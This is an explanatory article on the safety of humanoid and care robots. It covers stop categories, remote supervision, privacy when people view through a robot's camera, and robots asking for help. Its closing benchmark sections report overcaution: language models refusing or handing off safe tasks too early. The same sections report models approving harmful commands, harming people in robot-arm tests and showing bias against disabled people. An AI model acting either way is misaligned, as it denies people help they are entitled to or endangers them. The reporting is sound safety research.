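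All these protections depend on a working safety system. Prather and Keller explain that ISO 10218 typically requires the safety functions against the highest risks in industrial robots to reach "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. At just under that rate, one robot running day and night would average one such failure about every 114 years, but 10,000 robots could have almost 88 a year between them. Not every failure would injure someone, because the safety function also has to be needed at that moment.

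The measure works well for a switch or a brake but much less well for balance, because a humanoid can fall on a wet floor while every component is working. Prather and Keller therefore recommend a method from the car industry for finding dangerous situations in which nothing has broken. The blanket around the woman's foot is one example. If the sensors were never able to detect it, the robot could have a very low failure rate and still pull her over.

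### Three ways to stop a machine

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately. In category 1, it uses the motors to come to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and leaves the power on, so the motors can hold a position.

ISO defines a protective stop, which the safety system triggers, as an interruption that allows an "orderly cessation of motion". It can use any stop category that the risk assessment supports. An emergency stop, which a person triggers, must be category 0 or 1 under ISO 13850, so it ends with the motors off. That suits a saw but is awkward for a robot that needs motor power to stay upright or to hold someone up.

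Many robot arms have brakes that springs close when the power goes, so the arm locks instead of dropping. But Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid with every joint braked and the power off isn't necessarily in a safe state, because it may topple from the pose it froze in. That danger has little to do with the contact limits. A 66 kg robot whose centre of gravity drops 70 cm in a fall releases around 450 joules, whereas the collision between the 10 kg arm and the chest puts about one joule into the body.

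The IEEE study proposes a scale for what a robot does when someone presses the emergency stop, a part fails or the power goes. It is an example for future standards committees, not yet a standard. Applied to the bedside, it shows how different the results of one button can be:

| Level | What the robot does | With the woman half out of bed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cuts power to everything | It may drop her or fall on her |
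| 1 | Applies its brakes | She hangs in its arms, and a humanoid may topple |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space, whatever is around it | It may squeeze her or pull her with it |
| 3 | Looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state | It lowers her, if it judges the scene correctly |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure endangers nobody | It never puts her where a failure could drop her |

Level 2 makes sense in a warehouse but could be dreadful in a care home. The weakness of level 3, which seems ideal, is that it relies on the robot's sight and planning just when either may have failed. A variant of level 3 keeps enough power in the joints to finish the movement after the main supply is lost, which helps with a flat battery but not with errors in the robot's vision. Level 4 leaves the robot less to work out during an emergency because the designer has dealt with it beforehand. Level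 4 is the better aim for a robot that lifts people, even if it rules out some movements the robot could otherwise make.

### Lower, hold or let go

The right way to stop depends on what the robot is doing. Before it touches the woman, it can halt or back away. Once her weight is on its arms, it should usually lower her to the nearest surface that can bear her. If she is already standing, lowering her could put her on the floor, so the robot should probably hold her steady until a carer comes. If it has trapped her wrist, it should let go.

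Powered patient hoists commonly have an emergency stop and a separate control that lowers the person even when the electrical system has failed. A lifting robot could have the same two controls, with a mechanical damper that lets its arms sink slowly under the person's weight. The damper needs neither software nor power, so it can work when both have failed. Slow sinking is safe only above a bed or chair, so the robot should keep one under the person for as much of the lift as possible. EU machinery law allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, so the robot would not have to freeze mid-lift.

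An exoskeleton raises the same problem with less room for error, because the person is strapped in. If the joints of a supporting exoskeleton go limp, the wearer's knees may buckle, and if they lock, the wearer can't sit down or take a step to regain balance. Damped joints that let the wearer sink are a compromise, and they work best with a chair or a trained companion close by. ISO distinguishes these machines from powered walking aids, which a person can stop using by letting go. Its 2024 draft has a separate part on wearable robots, which includes what happens when power fails. ISO also defines a "low-power" wearable robot as one that its user can overpower. That is a good safety principle if the designer has the intended user in mind, because a person who needs an exoskeleton for weak legs may be unable to overpower a machine that any engineer in the laboratory could.

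The study mentions softer contact points, a lower centre of gravity and air bags for humanoids, as well as overhead gantries in hazardous areas. Some of these would work in a bedroom, but if a care home has to install a ceiling track to stop a humanoid from falling on residents, it might do better to use the track for an ordinary hoist instead.

Someone may also have to free a person after the robot has stopped. A protective stop that locks the brakes can leave the robot's arm across the woman's chest, and the carer may be alone with a machine as heavy as she is. The 2024 draft includes a clause on moving the robot in emergencies. A carer needs to know which lever releases the brakes and what will drop when she pulls it, and the release is worth practising in daylight.

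### Who can reach the control

In ISO 13482, an operator is the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot. A user may be the operator or only the person the robot serves. The woman in the night scene is a user but not an operator, so a maker could easily conclude that only staff need to reach the stop button, and put it on the robot's back.

A better arrangement has several controls, such as one on the bed rail, one on the front of the robot, and one on a cord or wristband that the carer wears. If the robot has to hold both of someone's hands, a squeeze sensor in its grip could serve as the stop. In an emergency, though, a carer may grab a portable control that has a flat battery or belongs to the robot next door. The 2024 draft has clauses on detachable controls, several controls for one robot, and preventing unauthorised or accidental use.

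The usual objection to putting stop buttons everywhere is that people will press them needlessly. A resident with dementia may press one out of curiosity, and a child will. If the stop always leads to a safe state, a needless press takes only a minute of the carer's time, so the home can install many buttons and let even people with poor judgement use them. If stopping makes the robot drop the person it is holding, the maker will want to keep the button away from residents, and then the person best placed to feel that something is wrong can't stop the robot.

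A robot that has stopped must not start again too early. In a factory, a robot may resume by itself when a worker has left the monitored area, but in a bedroom, the person who seems to have left may be lying on the floor where the sensors can't detect her. After any stop during a lift, it seems right for a carer to look before the robot moves again.

### What the standards cover

No standard yet deals fully with a humanoid that helps people at home or in a care home. ISO 13482 comes closest, although the 2014 edition excludes toys, medical devices and robots faster than 20 km/h. It requires designers to consider wrong decisions by the robot and differences in the knowledge, experience and physical condition of the people around it. It gives little guidance on how a robot should keep its balance. According to Prather and Keller, it calls for designers to minimise instability and refers them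 to stability tests for wheelchairs, which don't have to step to stay upright.

The revision reorganizes the standard around service robots in general. ISO lists new clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and much more detail on wearable robots. The 2024 draft drops the clauses on person carriers and sets no requirements for transporting people. A self-driving wheelchair would no longer be covered, and it isn't clear whether a robot carrying a resident to the bathroom would count as transporting her.

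Voting on that draft ended in November 2024, and ISO registered the final text on 24 July 2025. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no notice of its publication, so manufacturers still work with the 2014 edition, which is older than nearly every humanoid robot on sale.

A separate standard for robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, is further behind. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft in June 2026, and there is no sign that ISO has published it since. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access. It excludes robots under continuous remote control and robots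 that people wear or ride. For homes, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A care home that buys a two-legged robot could therefore find that ISO 25785-1 doesn't apply to it and that ISO 13482 includes little about falling over, unless the final revision of ISO 13482 is stronger here than the 2014 edition.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft in April 2026, would set common requirements for industrial robots and for service robots, which, according to its scope, people of any age or ability may use. China.com.cn's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) reports the publication of the first international standard for testing how legged robots move, including how well they cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. Such tests could help a buyer judge how often a robot is likely to stumble, but they don't limit how hard it may hit anyone. The new Chinese standards also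 measure performance without limiting force. They set a minimum success rate of 85% for grasping objects that deform or break easily, which is respectable for handling objects but far too low for gripping a person's forearm.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, makes a more basic criticism in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that safety isn't a property of the machine alone, because a robot changes what the people around it do, and they change what it perceives and does next. Lee says the revision of ISO 13482 acknowledges hazards from this interaction but sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for them. He adds that older people, the main intended users, have no systematic part in the working groups, even though those groups have to decide whose way of walking counts as normal.

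Part of this is too harsh. An ISO standard can't enforce anything by itself, and the 2024 draft has an annex linking it to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which authorities can enforce. The draft also has many clauses on verification, including for autonomous decisions and for people's awareness of the robot, and an example of how to test braking distance. But testers can measure braking distance with a dummy, and Lee's point is about what people learn to do. Each of a robot's movements might pass its test, and a resident could still fall. Suppose she finds that the robot slows down whenever she leans on it. She leans a little more each week, and the robot keeps adjusting, until one day it stops for a cat and she falls.

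Testing for that would take weeks with real people, including some who walk badly and some who forget what the robot is for. Prather and Keller suggest a test in which a robot hands things to a person or guides them while keeping its balance, which would be a start. They concede that a robot that does well in set tests may still do badly in real work, and that the possible combinations far outnumber the tests anyone could write. A trial with frail residents also has to protect them from the robot. Researchers could begin with healthy volunteers in suits that stiffen the joints, then move to residents with a carer beside each of them. This is slow and expensive, but it would cost much less than discovering problems after the robots are in thousands of homes.

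## Supervising robots from a distance

A manufacturer with robots in thousands of homes can't put a carer beside each one, but it can pay people to watch through the robots' cameras. In the night scene, the operator in another building would be one of these people. The operator's ability to help the woman would depend on how much the camera shows, how delayed the picture is, and which remote commands the robot accepts.

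| Remote role | Video it needs | Delay it tolerates | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring: receives alerts and calls someone | A still picture or short clip, sometimes none | Many seconds | None over the robot, but a reliable way to reach people on site |
| Advising: answers the robot's questions | A clear picture of the thing in question | Several seconds, if the robot can wait safely | Chooses between options |
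| Limited commands: stops, starts or sends the robot to a safe position | A live view of the robot and the people near it | About a second, if the robot protects people by itself | A few fixed orders |
| Teleoperation: steers the arms and base directly | A live, wide view with depth, and ideally a sense of touch | A few tenths of a second | Almost full control, within limits set on the robot |

The delays are rough. EU machinery law's supervisory function belongs in the third row.

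Teleoperation is by far the most demanding way to supervise a robot from a distance. In the 1960s, William Ferrell at MIT found that people who steered a mechanical hand through a delay moved it a little, waited to see the result and then moved it again. This works if the object stays still, but a person may move during the wait, for example by sitting up in bed. Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance*, tested delays on a surgical simulator. They considered delays of up to 0.2 seconds ideal and delays of 0.8 seconds or more unsuitable.

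### Who watches home robots now

1X has published more than most companies about how remote staff will work with its home robot. According to the company's product page, *NEO*, the robot works "autonomously by default", and the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert" for chores it doesn't know. Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a virtual reality headset.

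Remote operators have done much of NEO's work so far. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the voice that spoke through the robot when the Wall Street Journal tested it in October 2025: "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied to a reviewer that every action labelled as AI in the company's launch video was autonomous, and that 1X hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that he also admitted remote operators would do most of the work at first. In November 2026, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cited an assessment by MIT Technology Review that NEO still needs an operator for most tasks. That month, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called the robot "upcoming", so most of 1X's rules for remote viewing are promises to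 customers who are still waiting for their robots.

Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’* quotes 1X as saying that the experts who can take over its NEO robot remotely are "1X employees physically present in the USA". During a session, they see through the robot's cameras and hear through its microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners can set the hours when operators may take over, bar them from steering the robot into rooms such as the bathroom, and have people's faces blurred.

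The company also wants to use the video to train its AI. Børnich told the Journal that buyers accept a "social contract" to share data, but TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that 1X has said they can opt out of helping to improve the robot. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the published terms don't clarify which is right. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visitors and doesn't mention video from a robot or guests in a home. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) leave the terms of sale for later and restrict NEO to personal, domestic use, so a care home couldn't order one under them.

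A scheduled session with an expert also provides no supervision at other times, such as at night. 1X's experts mainly help with chores and teach the robot, but a family could easily mistake their work for a safety service.

Weave, a company in California, uses its remote staff more sparingly. When its stationary laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, gets stuck, a specialist takes over for five to ten seconds, according to *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026). The specialist sees through cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Noqta reports that Weave's mobile robot, Isaac 1, has a hardware control that disables the camera, but that the company hasn't fully disclosed its rules for operators' access.

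Devanthro, a company in Munich, comes closest to remote care. Its humanoid robot, Robody, uses AI for routine chores, and people can steer it through virtual reality. Devanthro says it has had robots in private homes since early 2024. According to its *Care sector*, care staff can log in immediately "if something happens", and relatives can join through a headset or laptop. The European Space Agency describes a planned service in which local nursing staff make some visits in person and others through the robot. This seems better than a distant call centre, because the nurse operating the robot may have met the patient and a colleague can drive over.

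### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a quantity called fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time a person then spends on it) + 1

A robot that works alone for 49 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 50. The person can help 49 other robots, one after another, before the first needs help again.

Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that no two robots need help at once. Suppose that 20 robots each need help 2% of the time, at random and independently. At a given moment, the probability that none needs help is 0.98²⁰, or 66.8%, and the probability that exactly one does is 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or 27.2%. For the remaining 6% of the time, about 29 minutes in an eight-hour night, at least two robots need help at once. With 50 robots, the fan-out limit in this case, that share rises to 26%.

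The woman in bed faces worse odds than 6%. When her robot needs help, there is a 32% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁹) that at least one of the other 19 needs it too, though hers may be first in the queue. A second operator would help a lot, since three or more of the 20 robots need help at once only 0.7% of the time. Real queues are somewhat longer than calculated here because a robot that is waiting still needs help when the next one calls.

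People also need time to work out what they are looking at. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added various waiting times to a simulation of drones. The predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost time when they no longer knew what was going on.

All this arithmetic assumes that the robots need help independently of one another. If they do, the probability that all 20 need it at once is 0.02²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴, which is negligible. But if the robots share a network that is down 0.1% of the time, all 20 lose their supervisor together for almost nine hours a year. More operators wouldn't help, because none of them could connect. A faulty software update, a fire alarm, or the hour each morning when most residents get up could also make every robot need help at once.

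When a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights in December 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo said afterwards that requests had piled up and that slow answers had contributed to congestion. The cars could wait in the street, but a robot partway through helping a woman out of bed may not be able to wait for an answer.

Robotaxi companies have also published some of the few real ratios of remote staff to vehicles. Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors has since closed, told CNBC in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. It also said that cars received help 2% to 4% of the time and that staff answered over 98% of requests within three seconds. In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.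 These are the companies' own figures, and their staff mostly advise the cars instead of steering them.

1X, Weave and Devanthro don't seem to have published comparable figures. Weave's five to ten seconds is how long a specialist spends on a correction, not how long the robot waits for it. A result from Figure, another humanoid maker, allows a rough guess at the fan-out. Its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it had never seen, and Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a human had to step in for safety. If failed attempts took the robot as long as successful ones, and an operator then redid each failed task at the same speed, the operator would spend 44 minutes for every 100 minutes of the robot's attempts. The fan-out would then be 100/44 + 1, or about three. Operators may well be slower than that, since NEO took two minutes to fold one shirt when a person steered it in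 the Journal's test.

### When the picture is late, frozen or incomplete

Communication delay can make a remote operator's command to stop arrive too late. In the earlier example, the robot's hand is 40 cm from the woman's chest and approaching at 0.5 m/s. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator, who reacts in 0.75 seconds, and the command takes another quarter of a second to reach the robot, the brakes start after 1.25 seconds. By then, the hand would have travelled 62.5 cm, so it would already have hit her. At 0.1 m/s, it would have moved only 12.5 cm. The robot therefore has to measure the delay itself and slow down as the delay grows. It should also discard old commands, because an order to move left makes sense only if she is still lying where the operator last saw her.

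**Lost connection.** The robot and the operator's computer can exchange a signal several times a second, so the robot detects a lost connection within a fraction of a second. It then has to back away or lower the woman by itself, as after any other stop. It should also call the carer through a separate system, such as the home's wired nurse call. When the connection returns, the robot should wait for a new order and not finish the old one.

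The robot can do this only if everything it needs is on board. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026) explains that motor control and safety monitoring already run locally, while the software that interprets instructions and surroundings often runs on distant servers. If a robot built this way loses its network connection while moving a person to a chair, it might keep its balance but be unable to recognize that it is holding a person or where it was taking her.

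A camera in the robot's head shows its hands well, but when the robot leans over the woman, its arms and her body hide the foot in the blanket. Other people can also block the view. In *NarraGuide* (2025), people toured a museum through a robot's camera, and one complained that passers-by blocked his view of the exhibits. A lifting robot needs sensors around its whole body that trigger a protective stop wherever the operator is looking, and it should pause if something covers the lens. A second camera in the ceiling would show more of the bed but give the woman less privacy.

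In 2024, hackers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in American homes and shouted racist abuse through their speakers, Australia's ABC News reported. NEO has hands that can move at 8 m/s, according to 1X, and its owner can steer it from anywhere, so a thief with the owner's login might be able to as well. In July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, barred new foreign-made models of advanced mobile robots from the American market, partly for fear of remote interference, but passwords for robots made in the US can also be stolen.

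A robot can't tell the owner from someone who has stolen the owner's password, so the limits on its force, its speed and the rooms it can enter have to apply to everyone who logs in, including the manufacturer's staff. Only someone standing beside the robot should be able to relax those limits, and a physical switch should cut off remote control. An intruder could still press stop while the robot is lifting someone, which is another reason to make every stop end in a safe state.

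### A stranger in the bathroom

People who are authorised to see a robot's video can misuse it, just as hackers can. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that pictures taken by test versions of an iRobot vacuum cleaner had ended up on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. The pictures had gone to contractors who labelled them to train iRobot's AI, and some of these workers shared them. iRobot said that the testers had agreed to send it video, but people who agree to help improve a product probably don't expect workers to share pictures of them.

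Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues distinguish three kinds of privacy that robots in aged care affect: control over personal data, respect for the norms of places such as bathrooms, and the right to refuse or pause a device. A remote operator can violate the norms of a place even if nobody records anything. The researchers also point out that consent is rarely a single event, because a person's cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit.

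An Illinois law in force since 2016 offers a workable model for consent to remote viewing when the person being viewed can't understand it. The law covers cameras that residents put in their own nursing home rooms. If a doctor finds that a resident can't understand what the monitoring involves, a legal representative or close relative can consent for her, but only if she hasn't objected. That person must first ask her, in front of a member of staff, whether she wants the monitoring, and explain who may see the recordings. The consent form also lets her require that someone turn the camera off or block its view while she is bathing or dressing. The law is about families watching over care rather than companies operating robots, but the same conditions would work well for a company's robot.

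A proxy's consent should go no further than the woman's own care requires. Her daughter might reasonably allow a nurse to look through the robot's camera after a possible fall. It is hard to see how she could allow a company to keep the video to train its next model, because her mother gains nothing from that and can't choose to contribute the video herself. Some people can decide this for themselves in advance. *Dancing robots bring support, company to Barcelona elderly* (Ferrer and Waldersee, 2026) describes a public pilot that places robots with people in early cognitive decline to improve remote assistance. Many of them can probably still say whether a stranger may ever see them undressed, and the project could record their answers now.

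By default, nobody should view the bathroom remotely. The exception is a brief look after an alarm, if nobody nearby can get there quickly and the person hasn't ruled it out. If the woman turns the camera to the wall, that counts as a refusal even if her daughter signed the form.

Visitors haven't signed anything, so a friend who comes for tea should learn at the door that a person elsewhere may be able to see and hear through the robot, and should be able to have it switched off or sent out without giving a reason. The roommate has a stronger claim because she lives there and can't leave as a visitor can. The Illinois law requires her consent too, and she can set conditions, such as pointing the camera away from her bed. EU data protection law largely exempts what a family does purely for itself, but not a company whose staff look into the home. The company needs a legal basis for processing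 the visitor's image and generally has to tell the visitor about it. Carers also appear on camera, often while they do intimate work, and their employer shouldn't use a safety camera to time them.

### Blurring, blocked rooms, lights and logs

Blurring faces protects people's privacy best if the robot does it before the video leaves the house, because the company then never has the clear version. But blurring also hides a grimace that would show the operator that being lifted hurts. The operator doesn't need to see faces for errands. If a task requires judging whether someone is in pain, a person in the room should do that.

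Blocking a room protects privacy more reliably because it doesn't depend on software recognising a body. But it also stops the operator from supervising the robot there, and people often fall in bathrooms. If NEO's operators can't take it into the bathroom, the owner needs to know whether it may still go in by itself, because it would then be unsupervised. A robot that touches people should stay out of a blocked room unless a carer is there, whether it is operated remotely or acting by itself.

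The Robot Report, in a commentary on 1X, recommends that the company disclose when a person is controlling the robot and protect the operator's anonymity. 1X's robot, NEO, shows its state with rings of light around its ears, but most visitors and many people with dementia won't know what the lights mean. It would work better for the operator to say, "I'm Anna, a nurse. I can see you through this robot. May I come in?" In the study by Zhong and Schmiedel, some residents were content for a robot to knock and enter, while another wanted it to ask permission. A remote operator should always ask, because residents can't tell from a knock that a person is watching through the robot. The resident needs only the operator's first name and job title, and the company can keep the full name in its records.

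Access logs should record who looked, when, through which camera and why, and whether anyone saved the video. They deter staff from misusing the cameras only if somebody reads them, and they can't show whether an operator photographed the screen with a phone. The family can also learn from a detailed log when the woman got up and how long she was in the bathroom. Relatives could instead get a short summary, such as the number of sessions that week and the reason for each, while an independent reviewer checks the full record.

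### Hazards that leave enough time

A remote supervisor may need three seconds to answer an alert, as Cruise's staff usually did, and seven more to understand the room, so the first useful order comes after ten seconds. That is soon enough when a delivery robot is stuck in a corridor, has entered the wrong bedroom or is about to repeat a reminder to take a tablet. A remote nurse can also talk to a resident who is heading for the front door in her nightdress and ring the carer. If the robot finds someone on the floor, the nurse can ask where it hurts and call an ambulance, but somebody else will have to help the person up.

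Ten seconds is far too long when a hand is about to hit a face, a humanoid is losing its balance or a wrist is caught in a joint. Direct control by a skilled operator doesn't solve this either. In the Journal's test, NEO nearly toppled over while an operator was steering it to close a dishwasher. Choking is slow enough for a remote supervisor to notice, but the person needs someone there to give back blows within a minute or two, so a feeding robot with only a remote supervisor is a bad idea for anyone who has trouble swallowing.

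Designers can move some hazards from the second group to the first by making the robot pause in positions where it can wait safely. Before the lift, the robot could stop with its arm beside the woman and send the operator a picture. The operator might see that she is lying too close to the edge or shaking her head. But the operator's approval, like a carer's, would cover only what was visible before the lift began.

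## Robots that ask for help or refuse

If a robot could recognise when it needs a person, nobody would have to watch it the rest of the time. A night carer could change the bedding upstairs and come down when the robot called. This works only if the robot calls at the right moments. If it asks too rarely, it will lift a woman whose foot is caught in the blanket, and if it asks too often, the carer will start tapping "yes" without looking.

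### Turning scores into a question

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that many later researchers have built on. In its example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each option is that option's score.

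These scores are unreliable by themselves, because a language model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A statistical method called conformal prediction corrects for this by comparing the scores with those from past cases in which people labelled the right answer.

Suppose a manufacturer has labelled 19 bedside situations and noted the score that the model gave the right action in each. The two lowest of these scores are 0.04 and 0.12. If the manufacturer accepts an error rate ε of 10%, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where

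*k* = (number of examples + 1) × ε = 20 × 0.1 = 2

(rounded down if necessary). The threshold is therefore 0.12, and the robot keeps every action that scores at least that much. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. With an error rate of 5%, *k* is 1 and the threshold falls to 0.04. The woman now sits up and says "Up, please":

| Possible action | Score | Kept at 10% error | Kept at 5% error |
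| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift her to her feet | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Raise the head of the bed | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Bring her walking frame | 0.11 | No | Yes |
| Fetch her a drink | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| Something not listed | 0.03 | No | No |

The robot asks in both cases, but it offers four options instead of two at the stricter error rate. If lifting had scored 0.91, no other action could have reached 0.12, so at the 10% error rate the robot would have lifted her without asking.

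If tonight's situation comes from the same mix as the 19 examples, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. The robot drops the right action only if that score is the lowest or second lowest, so the error rate is 2/20, or 10%. Poor scores from the model make the robot ask for help more often but don't raise this error rate.

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly more cautious threshold, in case the examples were unrepresentative by chance. With a target of 85%, their kitchen robot settled on a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It finished the task in only 76%, because the arm could fail to carry out a correct plan. It asked for help in 67% of trials. A care robot that asked that often while doing 40 tasks in an eight-hour night would call the carer about every 18 minutes.

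### Why homes strain the guarantee

An error rate of 10% is far too high for lifting people, and a manufacturer needs many more examples to promise a lower one. To promise one error in 10,000, it would need at least 9,999 labelled situations. A robot that lifted one woman four times a night would take almost seven years to collect them, and her condition would have changed by then.

Collecting examples from many homes is faster but relies more on the assumption that new situations resemble the old ones. The right action changes when a resident gets a new hip, a grandchild comes to stay, or a doctor prescribes a medicine that makes the resident dizzy. The threshold reflects the old mix of situations until someone collects new examples.

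The rate is also an average. If one situation in ten happens at night, a robot could meet a 90% target by being right in 99% of daytime situations but only 9% of night-time ones. So a care home should ask for separate results for nights and for residents whose speech or movement is unusual.

Finally, the promise that the robot will complete the task depends on people answering its questions correctly. Ren and colleagues imagine that users could state their true intentions while the robot collects its examples at home. Someone with dementia may be unable to do that, especially at night.

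### What has changed since 2023

Researchers now apply conformal prediction to more than a planner's choice between sentences. *CPNav* (2026) uses it for each step of a robot's route through an unfamiliar building. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), one version of a robot asks a person about the objects the request might refer to until it has identified the right one.

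Vision-language-action models produce movements directly, so there may be no list of sentences to score. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead calibrates the threshold of uncertainty at which such a model must call an expert. It tests each threshold by running whole tasks, because a doubtful movement early on can spoil the rest of the task. Testing whole tasks seems right for a lift, which can go wrong through a series of movements that each look acceptable.

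Other work aims to reduce needless questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model list what the person might want, with a probability for each wish, before it judges the robot's options. The robot then asked for help less often, and the model's sets of possible answers still usually contained the right one. Considering wishes first makes sense at the bedside, where a person sitting up looks much the same whether they want to stand or just to sit. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) argues that a model that predicts what someone is doing from their first movements needs reliable confidence as well as frequent correct guesses, because the robot may otherwise commit to an action too early.

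A simpler approach is to let a general-purpose model decide when to ask for help. This approach has no calculated error rate, so a buyer has to rely on tests.

### Testing robots run by language models

Google DeepMind has developed a series of tests called ASIMOV. In the first, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), models judged whether an instruction was desirable in its context, with and without being given a written set of rules called a constitution.

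*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark on American hospital injury reports. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging how an action would affect the risk was 74%. They did worse on videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury were off by up to 0.75 seconds on average. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers nearly 40 cm in that time. Smaller, faster models of the kind that can run on the robot itself generally scored lower.

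The third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for a human when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't include faults that occur partway through a task, and that no benchmark yet scores real robots with real users over repeated sessions.

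Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's new model halts a humanoid robot when someone is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. This is useful in a warehouse, but a robot that halts whenever someone is near can't help a person get out of bed. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare.

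Independent tests from November 2026 show how much of current models' error comes from recklessness and how much from too much caution. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,632 tasks with AI-generated pictures. In the 540 tasks that unfold over several frames, a model could proceed, refuse, ask a question, add precautions, recover from a failure or hand over to a human. To score, it had to choose the right response, explain the risk and propose a workable next step.

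| Model | Fully right | Safe tasks it didn't simply carry out | Harmful tasks it approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 42.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.8% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7B), a small model for robots | 9.6% | 1.8% | 83.5% |
| Small model trained on safety examples (4B) | 27.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

The last row shows a risk of training for safety. The extra examples raised the small model's score from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the model also called for a human too early when it could have recovered by itself. If a robot did this in a care home with only one carer at night, the home would soon switch it off.

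In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let six leading models control robot arms in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. The models did harm in 9.06% to 76.92% of runs, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Some also became overly cautious on the physical robot when people were present, though they had managed similar scenes in simulation. The researchers then added a second model to review the task, each action and each irreversible step, such as opening the gripper. With these checks, four of the six models did no harm on the physical robot. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and each task needed ten or more checks, so the researchers switched to a faster type of model.

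### How models treat disabled people

A robot may also be more willing to help some people than others. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, since published in the International Journal of Social Robotics. They gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, unfinished sentences about a robot's decisions, such as how far to trust a person it works with. They changed only the description of the person, for example to "blind", "autistic" or "older adult", and compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible endings.

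GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind, paralysed or "mute". It predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to keep far away. It chose a sad face for a robot meeting a blind person, and Mistral chose one for a robot meeting an old person. GPT-3.5 also gave able-bodied people low rescue priority, so the bias did not always run against disabled people.

In the second part of the study, the researchers gave models open-ended instructions, and the models accepted some that would cause serious harm, including taking away people's mobility aids. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024) lists the affected models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. According to Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, every model tested approved at least one seriously harmful command. The researchers want independent safety certification, as in aviation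 or medicine.

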